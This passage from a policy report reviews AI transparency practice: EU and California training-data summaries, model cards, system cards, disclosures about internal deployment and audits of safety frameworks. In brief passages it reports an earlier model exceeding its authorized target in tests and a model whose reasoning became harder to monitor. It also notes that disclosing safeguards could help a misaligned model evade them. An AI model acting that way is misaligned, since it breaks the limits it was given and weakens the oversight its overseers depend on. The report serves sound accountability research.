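- **Hedged wording.** OpenAI's measures for removing illegal content "may include" automated filters and keyword rules. The AI Accountability Lab found similar wording from Microsoft. Readers can't tell whether the company took these steps for the model in question.
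- **One document for several models.** The AI Accountability Lab criticized Google for grouping models that it thought differed significantly in their training. OpenAI applies its GPT-6 Astra disclosures on types and amounts of data to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", and so to models it may not have trained yet.
- **Documents that are hard to find.** The Commission wants summaries published wherever a developer distributes the model. OpenAI put its summaries in a general help page about the AI Act, and the auditors say they came across the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident.

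The template's fixed format doesn't guarantee direct answers, even to yes-or-no questions. One question asks whether the provider has commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders. Anthropic answered yes. OpenAI left both boxes empty, added and ticked a third marked "Other (see below)", and explained that its partnerships may include access to content, among other things.

In August the auditors found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since published summaries.

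### What developers posted in California

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's generative AI systems in five short paragraphs. The datasets contain "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video, and include material that "may be protected by copyright". OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and first used it in 2021.

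Much of the opening of OpenAI's posting seems to come from the older GPT-5 system card. The posting lists "data that we partner with third parties to access", alongside public data and data from users and human trainers. The system card has the same list in nearly the same words, in a sentence that Open Future criticized. So OpenAI apparently reused wording from a frontier document to meet a consumer duty, whereas critics of frontier transparency worry about borrowing in the opposite direction. The posting then refers readers to the system cards for more information.

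Google also wrote a single statement for products ranging from Search and YouTube to Gemini. As quoted by Shen and colleagues, it is as general as OpenAI's but a little more direct. Google acknowledges that some datasets "include aggregate consumer information and/or personal information", while OpenAI wrote only that some of its data "may" include such information.

Anthropic's posting is longer and goes through the law's twelve items in order. Shen and colleagues consider it the most detailed of the three. Its harshest critic, Johnston, argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that it fails even the law's minimum requirements. Anthropic gave no dates for when it first used its datasets, although OpenAI gave such dates for its own in a much shorter document. Anthropic referred readers to its system cards for the periods of data collection, but Johnston found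 none in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic also wrote that its data may include aggregate consumer information, to the extent that such information is present in its sources. Johnston points out that anyone could have written that without looking at the data.

Johnston also ran the posting through an AI detector, which classified all of it as AI-generated. This doesn't prove the posting is inaccurate, and Johnston's stronger evidence is what the posting leaves out. But if Claude did write it, drafting it may have taken Anthropic almost no work, and a ready-made form would have saved the company very little.

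xAI posted a summary too, which Johnston calls similarly vague, while suing to block the law.

The law firm Goodwin is less critical than Johnston. Its alert *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that OpenAI touched on all twelve categories and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified a specific dataset. Goodwin thinks both companies designed their postings to satisfy the statute without giving away trade secrets, and it expects other developers to base their own approach on them. If they do, two companies' cautious reading of "high-level summary" could become the accepted meaning before any court or regulator has considered it.

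A comparison with the EU summaries shows how much the format matters:

| | California posting | EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" of all types | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, with separate ranges for images, audio and video |
| OpenAI: named sources | None | Common Crawl and its own crawler, GPTBot |
| OpenAI: start of collection | About 2018 | About March 2013 for scraped data |
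| OpenAI: synthetic data | Used | Used, with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated it |
| Anthropic: amount of data | "Billions of tokens" | More than 10 trillion tokens of text |
| Anthropic: books | No mention of its book-scanning project, according to Johnston | Part of the data came from "acquired physical texts" |

The California postings describe whole product lines, while the EU summaries describe GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. That could explain some differences, but probably not the gap between billions and more than 10 trillion. Johnston had already argued that "billions" was far too low, because Meta trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion tokens. Neither OpenAI document explains the company's two start dates. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the 2013 date may refer to pages that someone else captured earlier.

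As predicted, specific fields for the most part drew out more information than open ones. Developers chose a size range when the form offered one, and Anthropic mentioned physical texts when a field covered other sources. But the format had little effect on disclosure of the list of scraped domains, which is what rightsholders most want to see. Legal risk is a plausible reason, as Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims about its training data.

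Companies defend vague summaries mainly as a way to protect trade secrets. Goodwin explains that many of them regard the choice and cleaning of data as their "secret recipe". xAI argued in its lawsuit that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). Open Future doubts that the EU summaries would reveal much, because it thinks all the major developers train on more or less the same public data. If so, their lists of top domains would be nearly identical, and the real secrets would be in how each developer selects and filters the data. The Institute for Law & AI argues that a company with a clever filtering method could disclose that it filters its data without revealing how.

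### Could a summary reveal hazardous training data?

Most of the information in these summaries has no bearing on catastrophic risk. A biosecurity expert has almost no use for knowing whether a developer scraped a particular newspaper, though it matters a great deal to the publisher. The names of the models that generated synthetic data could be more useful. If researchers discovered a hidden flaw in GPT-5.4, they would learn from OpenAI's summary that GPT-6 Astra was trained partly on GPT-5.4's output and might be worth checking. Anthropic named only broad types of model in the same field.

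The best case for a link is filtering, in which a developer removes dangerous biological or chemical material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and removed documents about biological threats from the training data of some. The filter searched for suspicious terms, then used a classifier to judge the documents it had flagged.

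The filtered models did little better than chance on questions about biothreats, while their unrelated abilities did not measurably decline. The researchers then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed. The models resisted this far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. This matters especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

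Filtering has limits, however. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. The models were also tiny by frontier standards, and multiple-choice questions only roughly measure the ability to help build a weapon. Even so, whether a developer filtered its training data is important information for a regulator or researcher assessing an open-weight model. Ordinary safety tests might not reveal it, because until somebody retrains the model, one that has learned to refuse dangerous questions can look much like one that doesn't know the answers.

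AB 2013 would reveal very little of this. Johnston criticizes the law for ignoring both the presence of biological weapons information in datasets and the steps developers take to filter it. The criticism is right about the presence of this information but slightly too strong about filtering, because the ninth of the law's twelve items requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data and for what purpose. A developer that removed dangerous virology papers would have to acknowledge some cleaning, but "to make our models safer" would probably be enough explanation. A developer that removed only duplicates and spam could also report cleaning its data, without mentioning that it left the virology papers in.

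For this item, OpenAI wrote that it processes data "to improve the performance and accuracy of our models" and didn't mention safety. In its EU summary, however, OpenAI wrote several times that it had filtered data for "quality and safety". Readers can't tell from either document whether that filtering covered pathogens, pornography or something else.

The EU template has a field for the removal of illegal content, but it covers only material that is illegal under EU law. The European Commission's main examples are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorized use of protected works. A bomb-making manual might count as terrorist content, but a published paper on how a virus becomes more transmissible is usually legal, so a provider wouldn't have to mention whether it removed the paper. Anthropic's answer in this field is one sentence about measures "such as active filtering,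 scoring, moderation, and blocking".

Another part of the template requires a provider that used only part of a large public dataset to describe its general approach to selecting that part. A developer that removed hazardous biology from Common Crawl therefore arguably has to outline its filter. OpenAI and Anthropic both named Common Crawl, but neither mentioned biological or chemical hazards. They may not have filtered for them, or they may have thought the question didn't cover such filtering.

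The audits can't settle this either. The 242 questions follow the template's fields and mostly assess whether rightsholders and people whose data was used could act on a summary. Pleias could earn its A+ without telling readers how it handled dangerous biology in its models' training data.

Frontier documents are a more natural place for information about filtering hazardous scientific material from training data. A large developer that relies on filtering would describe it among the mitigations in its SB 53 framework, though one that relies on other safeguards needn't mention it. The training-data template could reach many smaller companies that frontier laws don't cover if it included one more question, on which kinds of hazardous scientific material the developer removed and how it checked the result. The answers might need to go to regulators in confidence, because attackers would know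 which model to start with if a developer publicly admitted that its open-weight model had no such filter.

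## How model cards became transparency reports

Model cards, the older format that both SB 53 and the RAISE Act accept by name, were invented to show buyers and users where a machine-learning model works badly, and for whom. They weren't designed with catastrophic risk in mind. The system cards that frontier developers now publish are far longer and devote much of their space to weapons, hacking and loss of control.

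### A two-page form for narrow tools

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format after researchers had shown that commercial face-recognition systems made more errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women, than on others. Buyers had no good way to learn about such errors before using a system. The proposed card had nine sections and ran one or two pages. Its core was test results for different groups and for combinations of groups, such as age and race together, because a good average can hide a bad result for a small group.

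The paper included two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Each model has one job, so its developer can test how well it does that job. Frontier models are used for many tasks, and the harms in SB 53 come mostly from uses or behavior the developer doesn't want. The closest the original form comes to covering those harms is a line for "out-of-scope uses", which Mitchell and colleagues based partly on the warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is a warning not to use a model on very short texts.

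SB 53 adopted only part of the model card's form. *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, lists the law's seven general fields, from the developer's website to restrictions on use. They mostly match the card's first two sections, on basic details and intended use. The original card also includes performance measures, the data used in testing, the reasons for choosing them and the numerical results. SB 53 requires none of these, only that large developers summarize their risk assessments and the results. A developer that reported its biological-weapons tests in the style of the 2018 card would disclose more than California requires, so the vagueness of SB 53's risk fields doesn't come from the model card.

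The original format still works well for narrow tools. In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, with a card reporting its performance. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed the card in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the 2018 paper, was a co-author. They explain that platforms had been relying on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new abuse images. A platform that knows how often a classifier is wrong can better decide how many flagged images its staff should check. Platforms have to make that decision anyway, and according to Fung, Graham and Weil, disclosure tends to work when it informs a decision people already have to make.

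### What developers leave blank

Most developers who adopted model cards filled in only some of the sections. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face from October 2022. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

| Section | All cards with the section | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
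|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained a model, which they already knew, but much less often how well it worked or where it failed. The researchers found sections by searching for keywords, so the percentages show only whether a section exists, not whether its content is good. Among the most downloaded models, about 89% of limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production", compared with about 12% across the whole site. The popular models had longer and more complete cards, but also more text that could apply to almost any model.

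The software tools used to build the models also generated parts of their cards, including about 85% of the environmental-impact sections, and the wording matched the tools' templates exactly. Liang and colleagues welcomed this because the tools track carbon emissions as they train a model. A templated section can be informative, even if it looks like box-ticking, when the figure in it has been measured.

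In the same study, one of the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. Downloads then rose moderately compared with a control group of 92 similar models. So a basic card takes little time to write and may even attract users, but serious safety tests take longer than 40 minutes.

More recent studies also find gaps, though their methods differ too much to show a trend. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% covered evaluation metrics, far more than in the older study, but only about 20% discussed interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs). *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used Hugging Face data to generate standard inventories of models' components. On average, the model-card section of these inventories was only 19.5% complete.

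### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Hugging Face hosts tens of thousands of small projects, so its averages are a poor guide to the largest developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by Stanford researchers, covers those companies directly. It scores each company on 100 indicators, including the data, computing power and safety tests for its flagship model and what the company knows about how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports that it fell to about 41.

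| Companies | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs | 78 on average |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba | 36 on average |
| Mistral, Midjourney and xAI | 15 on average |

The fall is partly due to changes in method. According to Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy in 2025, added companies, and had to gather information themselves for six, including Anthropic and xAI. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition had submitted reports, and companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was among the best. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14 and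 Anthropic's by 5.

The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all placed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. The researchers found that companies usually disclosed evaluations of capabilities and risks in too little detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, which matters because a model may do well on questions it was trained on.

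The index came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it is a baseline and can't show what the law changed. A high score isn't a measure of catastrophic risk either, because a company can earn many points by describing its data, energy use and usage policies.

### Frontier cards in 2026

In September 2026 the newsletter Free Systems collected 22 model and system cards, totaling about 476,000 words. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, report that the system cards averaged 30,700 words. A card of that length is about 160 times as long as the average Hugging Face card in the 2022 data and would take most people around two hours to read.

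Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model in the first week of September. SB 53's general fields are easy to fill in, so the four risk fields are a better test of their cards:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Date on the card | September 1, in the week of release | September 3, in the week of release |
| Length | Anthropic's cards are the longest on average | About 28,000 words |
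| Risks assessed | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment and cyberattacks | Dangerous capabilities under OpenAI's safety framework, with separate chapters on alignment and monitoring |
| Main results | Could help make a known weapon but falls short of replacing rare experts; misalignment risk raised from "very low" to "low" | First OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity; reasoning became harder to monitor |
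| Outside testers | METR | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety lab |
| Other steps | Restricted access to Mythos and extra safeguards on Fable | Stronger safeguards for a "Critical" model |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable and Mythos 5.1 ties its tests to both the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written for SB 53. The card therefore serves as the transparency report for that framework, as the law allows. In the card, Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

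OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains results that readers couldn't have guessed from earlier system cards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days earlier, defines the Critical level as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In expert-led testing, Astra found such flaws in a browser and an operating-system kernel and built working exploits, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). These findings would help a company decide how much access to give Astra.

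OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the company's most aligned model. It reports that Astra never went beyond its authorized target in a new test, while an earlier model without its usual safeguards did so 48% of the time. But the system card reports a substantial decline in how well people can monitor Astra by reading its written reasoning. The two findings are compatible, but only the first is reassuring for anyone who has to supervise the model.

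Readers may have trouble finding the most important part of the Astra card, the chapter on dangerous capabilities, because it starts on page 71, after chapters on topics like health advice and factual errors. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), the equivalent chapter comes right after the opening material. The newer card also starts with a change log, which should make revisions easier to notice.

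### Do the risk summaries repeat themselves?

If developers treat model cards as a formality, their risk summaries should barely change between models. Anthropic published a card for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after the Fable card, so the two executive summaries are convenient to compare.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reuses whole sentences from an earlier model's card with the model's name changed. Both summaries open the risk section by stating that Anthropic tested the model's overall risk as its policies outline, and both report no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). The Opus 5.5 card also reaches much the same conclusions, that the model could help with known weapons but not new ones and that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is still low.

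But much of the detail is new, and some of it is unflattering. Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models Anthropic tested as agents without production safeguards. It did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in ones about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 on biology and explained that Opus 5.5 hadn't improved on several weaknesses that kept Mythos below the higher threshold. These disclosures count against the box-ticking prediction, at least for Anthropic, which publishes the longest cards. Similar wording can even help readers by making changed results easier to spot.

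The Fable summary names METR as an outside tester, while the Opus summary mentions only "external testing". This difference matters for SB 53 because, although both summaries arguably address how far third parties were involved, a reader can't judge an unnamed tester from the summary alone.

OpenAI reused a card more briefly in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents GPT-6.1 Terra under many of the original's headings, in the same order. Because Terra is a smaller relative of Astra, this probably saves work without hiding much. It would be a problem if a developer documented a much more capable model this way and left readers to assume that the old risk results still applied.

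Long cards are also hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that developers use different tests, or run the same test with different tools and settings. Their solution was to compress each model's record onto something the size of a Pokémon card, which is even shorter than the form Mitchell and colleagues proposed. A card that small can show a few scores side by side, but it has no room for the test conditions that make those scores hard to compare.

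### The thinnest documentation, from xAI

xAI, which makes the Grok models, is at the other end of the range. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model to come with any kind of extensive model card. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index of the collection, dates that model to August 2026. But Grok 4.5 was already out by July 21, when Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, covered its release. So xAI launched a flagship model without an extensive card more than six months after SB 53 took effect.

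This doesn't establish that xAI broke the law, since a page or two with a sentence on each risk field might be enough to comply. Grok 4.5 shows how much room the law leaves between publishing a long model card and publishing none. A reader comparing the risks of Grok 4.5 and Astra would have had far less information about Grok 4.5, though both companies sell to the same kinds of customers.

xAI's improvement with Grok 4.6 came after the law, but also after years in which its competitors published cards. The law may have contributed. If it had been the main cause, though, an extensive card should have appeared with the first Grok released in 2026, and it didn't.

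### What accepting existing cards may have changed

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets developers use a model card to comply, which may have helped preserve detailed cards. If the state had required a separate short report, some developers might have stopped maintaining their longer voluntary cards.

The evidence is consistent with this. The Astra card is OpenAI's longest in the Free Systems collection, which goes back to a model from April 2025, and Anthropic's cards are still longer on average. These two developers' cards, at least, haven't shrunk to the legal minimum. But both developers published long cards before SB 53 and have other reasons to continue, such as reassuring business customers, so they might have done the same without the clause.

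Under SB 53, however, a 28,000-word card and a four-sentence risk summary can both satisfy the same fields. The longer card may even carry more legal risk, because the ban on misleading statements applies to every additional claim about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exemption limits that legal risk, but a cautious lawyer could still recommend cutting a page that the statute doesn't require.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who writes book-length reviews of system cards, skips material that has to be there "in case something goes wrong" but looks as expected. Such material seldom changes a decision when the card comes out, but it could matter later, because an investigator can compare what the developer wrote with what happened. A routine test result is a more useful record than a routine assurance because someone can show that the developer got it wrong.

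My best reading of this evidence would be a low floor with several developers standing well above it.

### Models used only inside the company

SB 53 ties the transparency report to a model's release, so a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before it must publish a report. Employees may use the model to write training code, generate data or test its successors. If the model sabotaged this work, it could affect later models that the company releases.

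Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose what developers should publish or tell regulators. Their definition covers any model that does privileged work inside a developer, such as AI research or maintaining important infrastructure, even if outsiders can use the model too. A definition limited to unreleased models, they argue, would miss many that do safety-critical work inside a company but may also be available outside it. Their list has four categories, each with its own risks:

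| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main risks of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research tasks, differences from public models, share of internal computing | Reveals research strategy and may push rivals to speed up |
| Usage | Tasks, how long models work without human steering, share of training changes that experts review | Reveals proprietary methods and may attract criticism |
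| Safety measures | Monitoring, stress tests, results of misalignment tests | May help attackers, or a misaligned model, to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, responses to worrying behavior | May discourage a company from looking for problems it would have to disclose |

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing high-level summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Developers could also delay some disclosures, such as how an unreleased model relates to a public one. This is sensible for security, but the public summaries can again be too vague to inform experts. For example, a developer could safely publish a high-level statement like "We use internal models for coding and research" without telling experts anything useful.

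For developers that won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues give priority to four items:

1. which worrying behaviors the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond
2. how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
3. what safety measures apply to internal models
4. what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

A developer could answer the first three in general terms. The fourth requires a number, so it is harder to answer with boilerplate and easier to compare over time. If a company reported that experts reviewed 90% of changes in one quarter and 30% in the next, readers would know that human oversight had fallen sharply, even if the company revealed nothing about its code. They would still need to know how thorough the reviews were, which is why the item also covers methods.

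Some of this information already reaches the public. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosures that it ran a 24-hour alignment test before wide internal use of Mythos Preview and that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from the model. OpenAI's Astra card also has a section on internal deployment, but it takes up less than a page (page 7), compared with about 28 pages for the chapter on monitorability.

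A section in a system card is convenient for developers, but it may miss internal work unrelated to the model being released. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's internal use changes significantly. They don't estimate the cost, but they expect most of it to come from setting up the first report, since later ones could draw on existing cards and the confidential summaries that California and New York require. They also discuss making a report longer only when the risk has changed, so that a developer could otherwise mostly reaffirm its previous analysis.

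Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to the separate report they describe. It covers unreleased models and has sections on the review before internal deployment and the monitoring of internal use. The Opus 5.5 card then refers readers to it for the overall risk of misalignment. Reusing the report this way is useful, provided Anthropic updates it when a new model undermines its argument.

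Outsiders are even less able to check developers' claims about internal models than claims about public ones. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their statements form a written record that regulators can use later. That seems too optimistic, since the record helps only if somebody finds out what happened. Giving outsiders access works better. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment, although SB 53 doesn't require developers to give outsiders access.

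## What audits of safety frameworks have found

A safety framework commits a developer to future decisions, so auditors can check how much the developer has promised and whether those promises remain when it revises the framework.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and twelve of them did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries like aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. On each criterion, a company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject and 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" earns more than "we may consider".

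Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the strongest practice they found for each criterion, such as OpenAI's safety advisory group, G42's management risk committee and NVIDIA's emergency drills, would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Best developer | All the strongest practices combined |
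|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because banks and nuclear operators worked out risk committees and internal audits long ago, so AI companies only have to adopt them. Measuring the risk from a frontier model may require methods that nobody has developed yet.

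The frameworks were especially weak in four places:

- **Unknown risks.** Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for committing to look for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed, and the others scored at most 10%.
- **Acceptable risk.** Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be before it stopped.
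- **Loss of control.** The median score for safeguards against models escaping human control was 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do.
- **Independent checks.** Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail.

These scores are harsh partly by design, since the researchers compared a young industry with ones that have had decades to learn from accidents. They also took each document at face value, so a company can score well for promises it doesn't keep, and a careful company can score badly because it publishes little. The combined score of 54% may be harder to reach than it looks, because 16 of the 65 top scores came from companies outside the five leading developers, and it is easier to promise a lot if your models aren't very dangerous. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped G42 write its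 framework, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has newer grades, from July 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades safety frameworks as one of six areas. Five developers appear in both assessments:

| Developer | Score in 2025 | Framework grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
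| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two scales measure different things, so Anthropic's B- doesn't mean that its framework improved. But the rankings are similar, so it's less likely that either ranking depends on one group's unusual criteria. DeepSeek and Mistral, which Stelling and colleagues didn't score, both got an F from the Future of Life Institute.

The institute's reviewers also thought the leading frameworks were getting weaker. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause development near specified danger thresholds.

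### Measuring silent revisions

A reader who sees only the current framework can't tell that the developer used to promise more. Developers usually publish some account of each revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much a reader would learn from these accounts.

Zhu collected every public version of the same twelve companies' frameworks that could still be found. Seven companies had published more than one, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The procedure had four steps:

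1. List every commitment in the older version, from "we must" down to "we may".
2. Find its counterpart in the newer version and record whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it to another document. Then list any new commitments.
3. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters the commitment's scope, the threshold or event that triggers it, who carries it out, how firm it is, what the developer will disclose, or what happens after a given result. Rewording at the same strength doesn't count.
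4. Check whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

A change is announced if the reader would learn both, and silent if the account doesn't even identify the general topic. It is partially announced if the account identifies the commitment or its topic but not what happened to it. These real cases show the difference:

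| Developer | What changed | Developer's account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Quoted both phrases | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discussions on improving the framework went from every six months to at least every twelve | "Adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for speeding up AI research lost its example of a doubling in pace | Thresholds had been "sharpened" | Partially announced |
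| OpenAI | A commitment to enable outside research and government access became an optional clause on third-party evaluation | No mention | Silent |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that readers can't identify from the account. If M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partially announced ones, then:

Strict rate = (S + P) / M

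Lenient rate = S / M

Suppose a developer makes ten material changes. Its changelog describes four properly, gives only a topic for three, and omits the other three. For example, it might say "revised our testing schedule" when the developer has made the tests less frequent. The strict rate counts both the vague entries and the omissions, so it is (3 + 3) / 10, or 60%. The lenient rate counts only the omissions, so it is 3 / 10, or 30%.

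The result depends on how finely you divide the commitments. Suppose one of the three unmentioned changes deleted a list of three security checks. If you count each check separately, twelve material changes were made and five of them were unmentioned. The strict rate rises to 67% and the lenient rate to 42%, though the developer did nothing different.

### What readers can't see

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. For the other eight pairs, Zhu found 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and left 118 silent. That gives a strict rate of 64% and a lenient rate of 30%. When Zhu counted by section of the document instead of by commitment, the rates fell to 49% and 20%.

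Publishing a long explanation didn't do much to prevent unmentioned changes. Anthropic published over 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it has kept since 2023, but on the strict reading it did not mention 58 of the revision's 86 material changes. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Explanations that listed more separate items tended to do better, but eight pairs are too few to establish this.

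Redlines, marked-up copies showing every edit, work much better. Anthropic published them for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu excluded redlined revisions from the 64% figure because readers could see every change, so the figure is not an average for all revisions. Zhu traced one redlined revision, which had five material changes. The redline showed all five, while Anthropic's two written summaries alone would have left two undisclosed on the strict reading.

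In a 2025 news story, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had changed one of its earliest promises, about a future tier of safeguards called ASL-4. Anthropic's version-history page hadn't highlighted the change, but the redline linked there showed it.

Some developers also changed a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine cases. Most were harmless, such as spelling corrections, but in one, Meta narrowed its framework's scope to exclude models that merely match the best existing ones.

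The direction of the changes is more worrying than their number. Developers weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 75% of the commitments they materially changed (230 of 306, this time including xAI). On the strict reading, they were also more likely to make a change silently when it weakened a commitment (70%) than when it strengthened one (52%).

The 75% share of weakenings excludes 173 new commitments. Counting all of those as strengthenings would lower the share to 48% of all material changes. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75% to 70%.

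The gap between 70% and 52% shrinks to three points on the lenient reading (33% and 30%), so developers were about as likely to omit a weakening altogether as a strengthening. But when they weakened something, they more often named the topic without revealing that they had loosened the rule. This is less obvious than omitting the change, but it can mislead a hurried reader just as badly, because "we adjusted our thresholds" sounds like routine maintenance.

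### How reliable the coding is

The study's biggest weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. A Claude model assisted with the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction. Further Claude runs repeated the coding, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries on which any run disagreed.

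The models agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went, but much less on whether the developer had announced it fully or partially. On a sample of fifty entries, two other Claude models' agreement on this point fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. All the models came from Anthropic, one of the companies whose frameworks they were coding, and Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes.

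During the checks, the strict headline rate fell only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% as Zhu reclassified silent changes as partially announced. The finding that most changes are hard to identify therefore looks fairly reliable, but the 30% figure could change again if human coders repeated the work. Zhu has published the documents and the coding sheet to make that possible.

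There is also nothing to compare the rates with. Banks or drug companies might do no better when they revise their own safety policies.

### Justifying a change and listing it

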